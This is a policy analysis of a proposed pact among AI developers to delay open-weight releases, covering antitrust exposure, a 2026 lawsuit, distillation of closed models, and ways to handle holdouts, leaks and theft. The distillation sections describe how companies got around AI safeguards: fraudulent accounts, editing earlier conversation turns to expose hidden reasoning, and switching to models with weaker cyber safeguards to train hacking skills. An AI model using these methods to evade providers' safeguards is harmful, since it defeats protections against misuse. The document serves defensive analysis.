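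A pledge that supports an access bargain would be harder still to defend. Its purpose is to keep access to closed models valuable, so its text would be evidence that the signatories wanted to keep a product scarce. A government may have good diplomatic reasons for wanting that scarcity, but a company that profits from it would struggle to rely on those reasons in court.

Compensation also creates an antitrust risk. The weakest-link theory suggested that somebody would have to pay the developer that cares least about the bargain. If a closed developer paid Moonshot to delay its weights, the deal would resemble a drug company paying a rival to keep a cheaper generic off the market. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that such drug deals can violate antitrust law. Compensation from a government would be much safer.

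### The September 2026 lawsuit

Four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow their AI development, making subscriptions less valuable (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably in public. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply, in which he agreed that pacing was needed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators.

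*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They want an injunction and triple damages, so if a court found that subscribers had lost $10 million, the companies would owe $30 million.

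Amodei anticipated the legal problem, writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request as evidence that the companies understood the risk, and the companies' decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. A company that asks for permission should therefore wait for the answer. Even if the government had granted the waiver, it would not have covered the sample pledge, which is an agreement about products rather than a conversation.

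The companies can argue that executives who publicly favour slower progress have not agreed to anything. Signatories of the sample pledge would not have that defence, because "we will withhold if you do" becomes an agreement once seven others sign it. A public offer can be risky even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, which had told investors on a call the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival.

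Sharing release plans can also cause legal trouble. American Action Forum describes a settlement between the Justice Department and Agri Stats, a company that collected data from meat producers and allegedly helped them raise prices and cut output. Developers should therefore send their plans to the tester, not to each other, and the tester should publish only its decisions.

American law can also apply to foreign companies whose agreements affect American buyers. After a jury found that Chinese vitamin C makers had coordinated prices and output, a court ordered them to pay nearly $150 million. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 because Chinese law had required the coordination. Moonshot would therefore be safer following an order from Beijing than signing a voluntary pledge, even if both required the same restraint.

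The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. A developer could therefore adopt the six-month rule alone and risk losing customers, or all eight developers could ask Congress to impose it. American law generally protects joint lobbying even when the resulting rule would hurt competitors.

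### Guidance or an exemption

The US antitrust agencies, the FTC and the Justice Department, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors near the end of the Biden administration without replacing them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* recounts. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines. The institute, which favors free markets, requested "safe harbors", descriptions of safety and security work that the agencies would not challenge. The International Center for Law & Economics pointed out that much of the harm from legal uncertainty goes unseen, because companies narrow or abandon joint projects before anyone can sue over them.

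Several antitrust specialists have asked for guidance too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel that includes former senior officials of both agencies what the new guidelines should cover, and several members began by calling for the return of safe harbors. In *Antitrust*, the Chamber also asked contributors whether cooperation on AI safety fits existing law or needs clearer guidance from the agencies. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyber threats, and that the agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

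Agency guidance suits the kind of cooperation that Felstead (2025) discusses in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, such as joint testing and sharing information about dangers. It would protect the sample pledge much less, because it cannot stop consumers from suing, as they did in the September case.

| Legal cover | Would it stop a case by the agencies? | Would it stop a private lawsuit? |
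|---|---|---|
| Guidance that lists the pledge as acceptable | Usually | No |
| A law that exempts the pledge | Yes | Yes |
| A law that requires companies to withhold weights | Yes | Yes |

That is why the sample trigger includes an American law. The condition protects signatories, but it lets Congress block the pledge by not acting. In the earlier example, the eight companies had a 43% chance of all signing. If Congress had a 30% chance of acting in time, and the two events were independent, the pledge would take effect only 13% of the time. European and Chinese competition laws also restrict agreements to limit output, so the companies might need permission there too. The pact would lose much of the speed that made it attractive, although the companies could still agree on the text while legislators worked.

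### Who would profit

Companies that sell closed models would gain customers if the best open models were released later. Critics raised this objection during the July 2026 dispute over Chinese open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and others warned that the largest companies could use safety rules to shut out competitors. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that plentiful open models could reduce their profits.

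A company's commercial interest does not always predict its position on open weights. OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, yet both signed the industry letter supporting open weights. OpenAI told Axios that progress by Chinese open models was no argument against openness, and it asked for a national framework to test new models and manage their risks. Amodei replies that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer cut off access, update safeguards or stop misuse, an argument that can be correct even if Anthropic profits from it.

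Amodei (2026) also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company, Anthropic, has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The essay proposes audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development, all of which would burden closed developers as well as open ones.

Those proposals answer the charge of self-interest better than the sample pledge would. Anthropic has never published Claude's weights, so it could promise to delay publication without changing what it does, while Moonshot would have to change its whole release strategy. The pledge would also hurt researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. The six-month rule would limit that harm, but it would not spread the burden fairly.

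Closed developers could share the burden by giving researchers and maintainers of important software free access to their best models while the pledge lasts. They could also promise not to raise their prices. Each company would have to make that promise separately to a government, because a price agreement among rivals would be even harder to defend in court than the pledge itself.

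## Distillation from closed models

Giving researchers free access to closed models would carry a risk, because any customer can save a model's answers and train another model on them. This is called *distillation*, and it gives the new model some of the original's abilities without requiring its weights. A developer can therefore keep its weights secret and still see a competitor publish a model with many of the same skills.

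Distillation can also increase the number of developers that must join a restraint. In the earlier example, A, B and C had to sign because they published within five months of the frontier, while D and E could stay out because they lagged it by six and nine months. If distillation cut their lags by a third, D would publish at four months and would have to sign too. If it halved them, E would publish at four and a half months, and all five developers would have to sign.

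### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the technique as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large model to a smaller one with little loss of performance. Most developers use it on their own models. The simplest version has three steps:

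- the developer writes many questions or tasks in the area it wants to improve, such as repairing software;
- it sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and discards any that fail a check;
- it adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to produce the remaining answers.

The student can learn faster if the developer sees more than the answers. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the text shows only the word it picked. Suppose the teacher gives three words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. From text alone, a developer would have to repeat the query about 230 times to estimate the 30% figure with a typical error of three percentage points. With the full probabilities, one query is enough. The developer can then train the student to minimise

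−Σ p(w) log q(w),

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for word w and q(w) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two agree on every word. Closed services usually return only text, or the probabilities of a few likely words. Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher gets all of them.

Reasoning text, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer, is probably even more valuable. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, while the reasoning runs to thousands of words and shows how to break the problem into parts. A student model trained on the reasoning can imitate the method.

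A teacher can also help without supplying answers to copy. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that developers use stronger models to invent practice tasks, remove errors from training data and grade a student's attempts. Grading is useful in reinforcement learning, where the student tries a task and gets a reward for succeeding. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large piece of software still works after translation into another programming language.

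### How much ability transfers

Early experiments suggested that distillation was superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but had improved little on tasks that the training answers didn't cover.

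Later student models improved more because developers trained them on reasoning text and started with stronger models. When DeepSeek introduced R1 in January 2025, it also trained an existing open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The student scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 and 47% for the same starting model trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could see all of its reasoning, so a company collecting answers from a rival's closed model should expect a smaller gain.

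Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, student models improved significantly at coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than Chinese companies had collected from Claude. A student could become more useful for dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either subject, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. If that is right, a developer cannot keep a student harmless just by leaving dangerous topics out of its questions.

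Distillation leaves most of the teacher's safeguards behind, since the student learns from the teacher's answers and not from the filters around them. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that a White House memorandum of April 2026 concluded that copies fall short of the full abilities of American models. A company also has to train a good large model on ordinary text before distillation can help it much, and few newcomers have the chips to do that.

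Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February 2026 contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At $20 per million, the list price of Claude Opus 5.5's output, those tokens would cost $3 million to $8 million, a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading model.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their models on its answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It identified the companies from network and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

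In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies, including the original three.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
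| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; accused of running a reseller | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count; accused of buying transcripts | |

The increase may partly reflect better detection. The totals also probably overstate how much training data the companies gained, because some of the exchanges had another purpose. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

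Other American developers made similar complaints. In February OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect OpenAI models' outputs and found ways around its access restrictions, as Just Security recounts. Google reported a campaign of about 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, but did not name the company responsible. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

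In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting abilities from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (CyberInsider). Caixin Global (2026) quotes a more specific allegation, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot would have had to work quickly, because the June shutdown of Fable 5 ended less than three weeks before K3 appeared.

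China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the American accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). Peng's (2026) *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* reports that Beijing also warned of retaliation. But China's internet regulator then began investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive user data to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The investigation suggests that officials in Beijing did not simply dismiss Anthropic's account, though it doesn't confirm that the account is true.

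### How much Chinese progress owes to distillation

The American agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy (CyberScoop). CNAS reaches a similar view, mainly by inference. It argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to spend so much effort on a technique that did not work. It also argues that China's industry for commissioning expert training data is small, so its developers must be getting such data somewhere else. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who urged Chinese AI companies to end "their reliance on shortcuts".

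CNAS also finds that the three companies in Anthropic's February count together collected at least 23 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimated DeepSeek had used for one stage of R1's training. At the same average length, DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges would contain only 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than that estimate. The September count for DeepSeek was about 80 times its February count.

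Many researchers doubt that copying explains the results. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude to build K3, experts pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's own technical innovations. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, takes a middle position in *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* It credits Chinese companies with excellent researchers and strong base models, and argues that distillation mostly shortens the expensive final stage of turning a good model into a near-frontier one.

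Nobody outside the companies can determine by experiment how much distillation has helped Chinese models. According to CNAS, a clean test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results don't settle the question either. Chinese models are closer in performance to American ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles, which might be because coding skill is easier to distil or because Chinese companies care more about coding.

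The evidence that Chinese companies collected answers on a large scale is fairly strong, since several American companies and agencies reported it. But Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's and OpenAI's logs. According to Caixin Global, the two companies also pushed hard for the government's investigation. The evidence on how many months distillation saves is weak.

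Z.ai's next major model, GLM-5.5, may provide better evidence. The company planned to release it in November 2026 but missed that date, partly because American developers had made their models harder to distil, according to a source cited by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. If GLM-5.5 arrives unusually far behind the closed models, this would suggest that Z.ai had depended on distilling them. But a chip shortage could have the same effect. Since 19 November, data centres outside the United States have needed an American licence to supply Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Moonshot depends heavily on such data centres, while Z.ai has partly opened one of its own with Chinese chips, so a delay at Z.ai would be somewhat better evidence about distillation than one at Moonshot.

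### Why the sellers must act together

A company that can't distil one closed model can try another. Anthropic watched Z.ai do this before the release of GLM-5.3. Z.ai wanted to make its model better at hacking and began with Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

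The same thing seems to have happened across the industry that autumn. In October IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) described allegations that the two companies had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. On 26 November Reuters, citing a person familiar with Moonshot, reported that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy, and that the safeguards had slowed its work. Constantin notes that Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

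Protection against distillation therefore also follows the weakest-link rule, but it depends on the companies that sell access to models rather than those that publish weights. If Anthropic alone had blocked distillation completely in October 2026, the best available teacher's score on the index quoted earlier would have dropped from 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) to 53 (GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon). If OpenAI had blocked it too, the best score would have stayed at 53 until Google did the same.

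That five-point drop could matter a good deal because Moonshot's own Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55. A teacher model scoring 53 could offer it little general improvement, though the teacher might still be better at particular skills. But one company's protection lasts only until a rival sells an equally good model, and Reuters' source said that Google's and Meta's latest releases had made those companies attractive substitutes.

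Negotiators would therefore need a second list of parties, which overlaps with the list of developers asked to withhold weights.

| Party | What it sells | Required to sign the sample restraint on weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | Access to their own frontier models | Yes |
| xAI | Access to its Grok models | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google as cloud providers | Access to several developers' models | Only Google |
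| OpenRouter and similar services | One connection to many companies' models | No |

Cloud providers may be the hardest to persuade. CNAS points out that a developer loses more by helping a competitor than it earns from the competitor's fees, while a cloud provider gains from offering as many models as possible, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's. Amazon also promises its cloud customers not to share their requests or the models' answers with the companies whose models they use, so Anthropic may be unable to tell when someone is distilling Claude through Amazon.

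All the companies in the table are American, so one American law could set the same rules for every seller. That is easier than binding the publishers of weights, many of whom are Chinese. A private agreement among the companies would be riskier, because a joint refusal to serve particular customers can lead to antitrust claims.

### Published models as teachers

Once a company publishes a distilled model, everyone else can distil from it without facing these defences. They can run it on their own machines, see its full probabilities and reasoning, and query it as often as their hardware allows. They can also do this legally if the licence permits it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs.

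Western developers already train models on data generated by Chinese ones. Sequoia Capital reports that Thinking Machines trained the base of its Inkling model independently but used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning. If Moonshot distilled Claude to make K2.5, some of Claude's skills may have reached Inkling through Kimi. Thinking Machines then published Inkling's weights as well. Many more developers modify the weights of Chinese models. Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

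One leak can therefore help developers that never had an account with the original seller. A newcomer still needs a base model, but it can skip much of the costly work of training that model to use tools or solve long problems. This may be one reason the number of capable publishers grew so quickly in 2026.

A restraint on releasing weights would gradually deprive newcomers of up-to-date open models to learn from. Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched the best closed models of early September 2026. If the leading publishers stopped releasing weights that December, a newcomer could keep learning from K3.1 Pro, but a year later the model would be about 15 months out of date. The newcomer would then have more reason to distil closed models, so sellers' defences against distillation would become more important as the restraint succeeded.

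Sequoia Capital proposes that American developers sell the right to train on their models' outputs. Only verified companies from the West and allied countries could buy it. The seller would meter and audit their use, could offer a model somewhat behind the frontier, and could exclude the most sensitive biological and cyber skills. Such sales would reduce Western start-ups' dependence on Chinese models for distillation. They could also shorten the open lag, because Sequoia would let buyers publish the models they train. An access bargain could include such sales if every buyer had to follow the same six-month rule as the signatories.

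### What the defences can do

Sellers can check who their customers are. Anthropic requires some accounts to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans those that fail. This makes a distillation campaign harder, but resellers can supply accounts in other people's names. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, Alibaba moved its requests to another group.

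Distillation is easier to detect across many accounts than in one. Alibaba's requests peaked at nearly 3 million a day, sent through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 a day per account, which a programmer running several AI agents might send. The pattern becomes suspicious when requests from thousands of accounts target the same narrow skill. Because distillers spread their requests over several providers, each provider sees only part of the pattern.

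Providers could find more distillation campaigns by comparing warnings, and Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies. CNAS suggests a shared database of coded fingerprints of suspicious requests, which would let companies find matches without revealing what customers wrote. CNAS would build the database on the Frontier Model Forum, which xAI had not joined by June 2026. Companies are cautious about such sharing because of antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the FTC to confirm that both laws allow it.

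Hiding a model's reasoning withholds some of the most useful training material. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of the reasoning, and with Fable 5.1 it began preventing new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of getting a model to reveal its reasoning. Chinese companies had obtained some hidden reasoning despite earlier protections. Even if the reasoning were perfectly hidden, they could still use a model to grade a student model's work or write practice tasks. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to check how a model reached its answer.

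A seller could instead give worse answers to suspected distillers. The three US agencies recommend targeted changes to responses along with better detection and information sharing, according to eSecurity Planet. A mistake could harm a legitimate customer, who would not know why the answers had become worse.

Legal action is easiest against the resellers. Using stolen cards or false identities is probably a crime under American law, but many resellers operate abroad and can reopen under new names. CNAS recommends sanctioning the resellers first, then the Chinese developers if they continue. It wrote on 2 June that the Commerce Department did not think export rules could control API access, but the department's order to Anthropic ten days later suggests otherwise. Lawfare doubted in the spring that the White House's plans would frighten Chinese companies, and the counts from May to July suggest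 they did not.

The surest defence against distillation is to sell to very few customers. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. An access bargain can't rely on this defence, because it has to offer foreign governments a model worth having, and any of them could pass the model's answers to a developer at home. The agreement would have to forbid training on the outputs and let the provider monitor for violations. Governments may find such monitoring hard to accept. Among the requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude, Anthropic found surveillance footage from a user it believed had ties to the Chinese military. A government that knows about that case may prefer a weaker model that it can download and use in private.

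## Dealing with developers that stay out or leave

Governments that prefer models they can download give developers a reason to keep publishing weights, even when most rivals withhold theirs. A *holdout* is a developer or state that stays out of an agreement after others have asked it to join. The signatories can pay a holdout to join or penalize it for staying out. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, did both, and nearly every country joined.

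### Trade limits and money in the Montreal Protocol

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* sets out the treaty's rules on trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the main chemicals, CFCs and halons, from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. They also had to stop importing certain products containing these chemicals from non-members, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these bans by proving that it met the same limits as members.

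OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how the main holdouts came to join. South Korea joined in 1992. It could probably have become self-sufficient in the chemicals the treaty controlled, since its factories supplied 36% of its needs in 1989 and 52% a year later. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets.

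India and China, which had nearly 40% of the world's people, would not join the treaty without financial help. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of complying. It started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Few developing countries had joined before then, but by 1997 the treaty had 163 members. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

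The OECD warns that nobody can separate the effects of the trade limits from those of the money, because developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and substitutes turned out cheaper than expected. Still, the threat of trade limits seems to have mattered most for a country that depended on exports, and the money for two countries with huge domestic markets.

Part of the threat to Korea later proved unworkable. The treaty allowed members to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 experts concluded that inspectors could not tell whether finished electronics had been made with the chemicals, and the members dropped the idea. A ban on software written with a holdout's AI model would have the same problem, because the finished program rarely shows which model wrote it.

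### How large a penalty has to be

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculated how trade penalties might affect climate policy. Members of his hypothetical club set a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The table shows his example for the United States, with a carbon price of $25 a ton and every other high-income country already in the club.

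| Tariff on non-members | US gain if it joins | US gain if it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion a year | $7.0 billion a year | −$8.2 billion a year |
| 4% | $35.5 billion a year | −$8.6 billion a year | $44.1 billion a year |

The tariff changes the advantage of joining by $52.3 billion. About 70% of that comes from tariffs the United States would charge the remaining outsiders, and the rest from tariffs it would avoid.

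Nordhaus ran the model for 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 and tariffs up to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 2% or more brought in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside, because a higher carbon price makes membership more expensive but leaves the penalty unchanged. For AI, this suggests that a given penalty is more likely to enforce a six-month delay than a permanent ban on publishing weights.

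Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, but Beijing has threatened to do so over accusations of distillation. AI also differs from climate policy in what a holdout gains. In the earlier example, seven publishers shared a market worth 12 units a year, and the last one left got all 12. Suppose the signatories' governments forbid companies on their territory to host the last publisher's models or pay for them. If this cuts off a share m of its customers, the publisher earns 12 × (1 − m). If it loses half its customers, it earns 6, so the signatories must pay it more than 6 to join, instead of more than 12. The ban would have to cut off 86% of its customers to reduce its income to the 1.7 units it earned before anyone signed. The penalty therefore reduces the payment needed to get the last publisher to sign, but is unlikely to replace it altogether.

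### What signatories could offer or refuse

Computing power is probably the best offer for Moonshot, which is short of chips. The US government already limits chip sales to China, so threatening to limit them would add little pressure. It should offer rented computing power rather than relax the limits, because a data centre can cut off a tenant as soon as it publishes weights, whereas a developer keeps any chips it has bought.

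The Montreal fund also pays project by project instead of paying everything at the start. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The US government could do something similar with its licences for foreign data centres that supply Chinese AI companies, renewing them monthly for developers that withhold their weights.

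Access to closed models is less attractive to a developer whose own models are nearly as good, and it would let that developer distill the closed models by training on their outputs. Offering access suits governments of countries that have no frontier developer.

A Chinese holdout would have an answer to each of the main penalties:

| Penalty | What the holdout loses | How it could respond |
|---|---|---|
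| Websites refuse to carry its weights | Casual users | Use its own site, a Chinese site such as ModelScope, or file sharing |
| Cloud companies refuse to run its models | Business customers abroad | Rely on Chinese clouds and on customers' own machines |
| Suppliers refuse it chips and computing power | Speed in training its next model | Use Chinese chips and accept delays |

Refusing to run a model on cloud services would do more to protect an access bargain than removing its download page, which would do little. Many governments could not run a model as large as Kimi K3 on their own hardware, so if no company in a signatory country would run it for them, they would have to rent from a Chinese cloud or do without.

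Refusing computing power would hurt Moonshot, which relies on foreign data centres, more than Z.ai. The Chinese government, which uses open models to win influence abroad, could also make up a company's lost income at little expense.

Penalties would work best on holdouts in smaller countries. A start-up in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates that trains on American chips and sells through American clouds is in much the same position as Korea's electronics exporters were. China is closer to where it was in 1990, when it could wait for a better offer. The signatories would probably have to give China something it wants, and its own licensing system could then stop the releases.

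Governments, rather than companies, should impose these penalties for antitrust reasons. Governments could also copy the Montreal exemption for outsiders that comply, so that a developer that followed the six-month rule without signing would keep its chips and hosting. That would help a Chinese company that could not be seen to join an American-backed pact, or an American company whose lawyers would not let it sign.

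### How exclusion can help open models

An access bargain depends on having governments as customers, and penalties may frighten them. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a workshop on 17 June 2026, five days after the American order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5. It reports that other countries worried less about what the model could do than about Washington having a "kill switch". It predicts that governments will seek guaranteed access to foreign models while building a fallback at home, which could be a modified foreign open model.

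The risk of losing access can outweigh the benefit of a deal. In the earlier example with a six-month lag and a two-month wait, the government gained 6 units from access and lost 5 from the limits. If the limits still applied after a cut-off, a one-in-six chance of losing access at the start would bring the expected net gain down from 1 unit to zero. A contract could reduce this risk by requiring notice before any cut-off and by ending the government's obligations when its access ends.

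Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance also doubts that other countries see the United States as a reliable partner. It thinks a deal is most likely with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Many others could meet most of their needs with less advanced models and would want the most advanced ones only for a few special purposes. Some might pool their buying power to support a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, independent of both the United States and China. They would struggle to organise this, and the United States might obstruct them.

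The signatories should therefore penalize the developer and the companies that host its models, but not users. If they cut off a health ministry because it also ran Kimi in its hospitals, other ministries would have good reason to download a copy while they could.

### Deterring a breach

A signatory that openly publishes forbidden weights will be caught within hours, but nobody can recall the copies, so punishment can only work by deterring the release. If publishing is worth G to a company, the penalty is P, and the chance of proving the company responsible is q, the penalty deters a company that cares only about money when qP > G.

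For an open release, the chance of being found out, q, is close to 1, so a penalty of just over 12 units is enough to deter a company that would gain 12. If the company disguises the release as a leak and has a 25% chance of being found out, the penalty has to exceed 48, which might be more than a start-up has to lose.

The signatories could collect a deposit from each company when it joins, which is easier than collecting a fine later from a company abroad. If a company can't afford the deposit, the signatories could instead threaten to stop supplying it with computing power. But that threat weakens as the pact nears its end. A company that receives one unit of computing power a month for a year would forfeit ten units by publishing its weights after the second month, but only one by publishing them after the eleventh. The supplier should therefore hold back a large share of the computing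 power until after the final month.

### Leaks and theft

Meta's first LLaMA models show how little control a developer has once it shares weights with many people. Meta announced the models in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which let users share them directly with one another. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not remove the ones people had saved, and within weeks hobbyists were running LLaMA on laptops. In July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use them commercially.

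Nothing suggests that Meta arranged the leak. But a company that wanted to get around a pact could send its weights to hundreds of nominal research partners and wait for one to leak them. It would gain users and attention while denying that it had published anything.

The pact could limit how many outsiders may hold a copy of the weights and require the developer to mark each copy by changing its weights slightly. The marks might identify the source of a leak, although a determined leaker could weaken them by training the model further.

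Theft is harder to handle fairly. If the pact never holds a company responsible for stolen weights, any company that secretly releases its weights will claim they were stolen. But always holding companies responsible would punish those that really were robbed. A compromise would hold the company responsible unless it had passed an agreed security inspection and could show investigators, from its own records, how the thieves got in.

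Even a small risk of theft adds up across companies. If each of the eight companies on the sample list had a 3% chance each year of having its best weights stolen and published, the chance of at least one such release in a given year would be 22%. Theft from a company with a closed frontier model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, would be the worst, so it is reasonable to ask those companies for the strictest security. A state that steals weights would probably keep them secret. It would not need to buy access, but the model would keep its value for every other government.

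### The naval treaty that planned for a holdout

Negotiators in the 1930s had to decide what would happen to a limit on warships if a major naval power rejected it. On 25 March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty in London that limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches. Under the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 had not accepted it by 1 April 1937.

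Early in 1937 Japan was the only major naval power still opposed to limiting battleship guns to 14 inches, according to a State Department telegram. Hull (1937), in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*, reported that the Japanese government objected to limits on the type of ship without limits on the number. Britain's foreign secretary told Parliament that Japan had formally refused on 27 March (Hansard, 1937). In June the Americans asked the other powers once more to stay at 14 inches. In July the Americans announced that their two new battleships would carry 16-inch guns, according to Papers Past's *Mounting Big Guns*.

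The refusal raised the limit on gun size for everybody, but the tonnage limit stayed in force, as did the duty to give four months' notice before starting a ship. Moving early put Britain at a disadvantage, because it had begun two battleships with 14-inch guns in January 1937 and kept that design after the limit rose.

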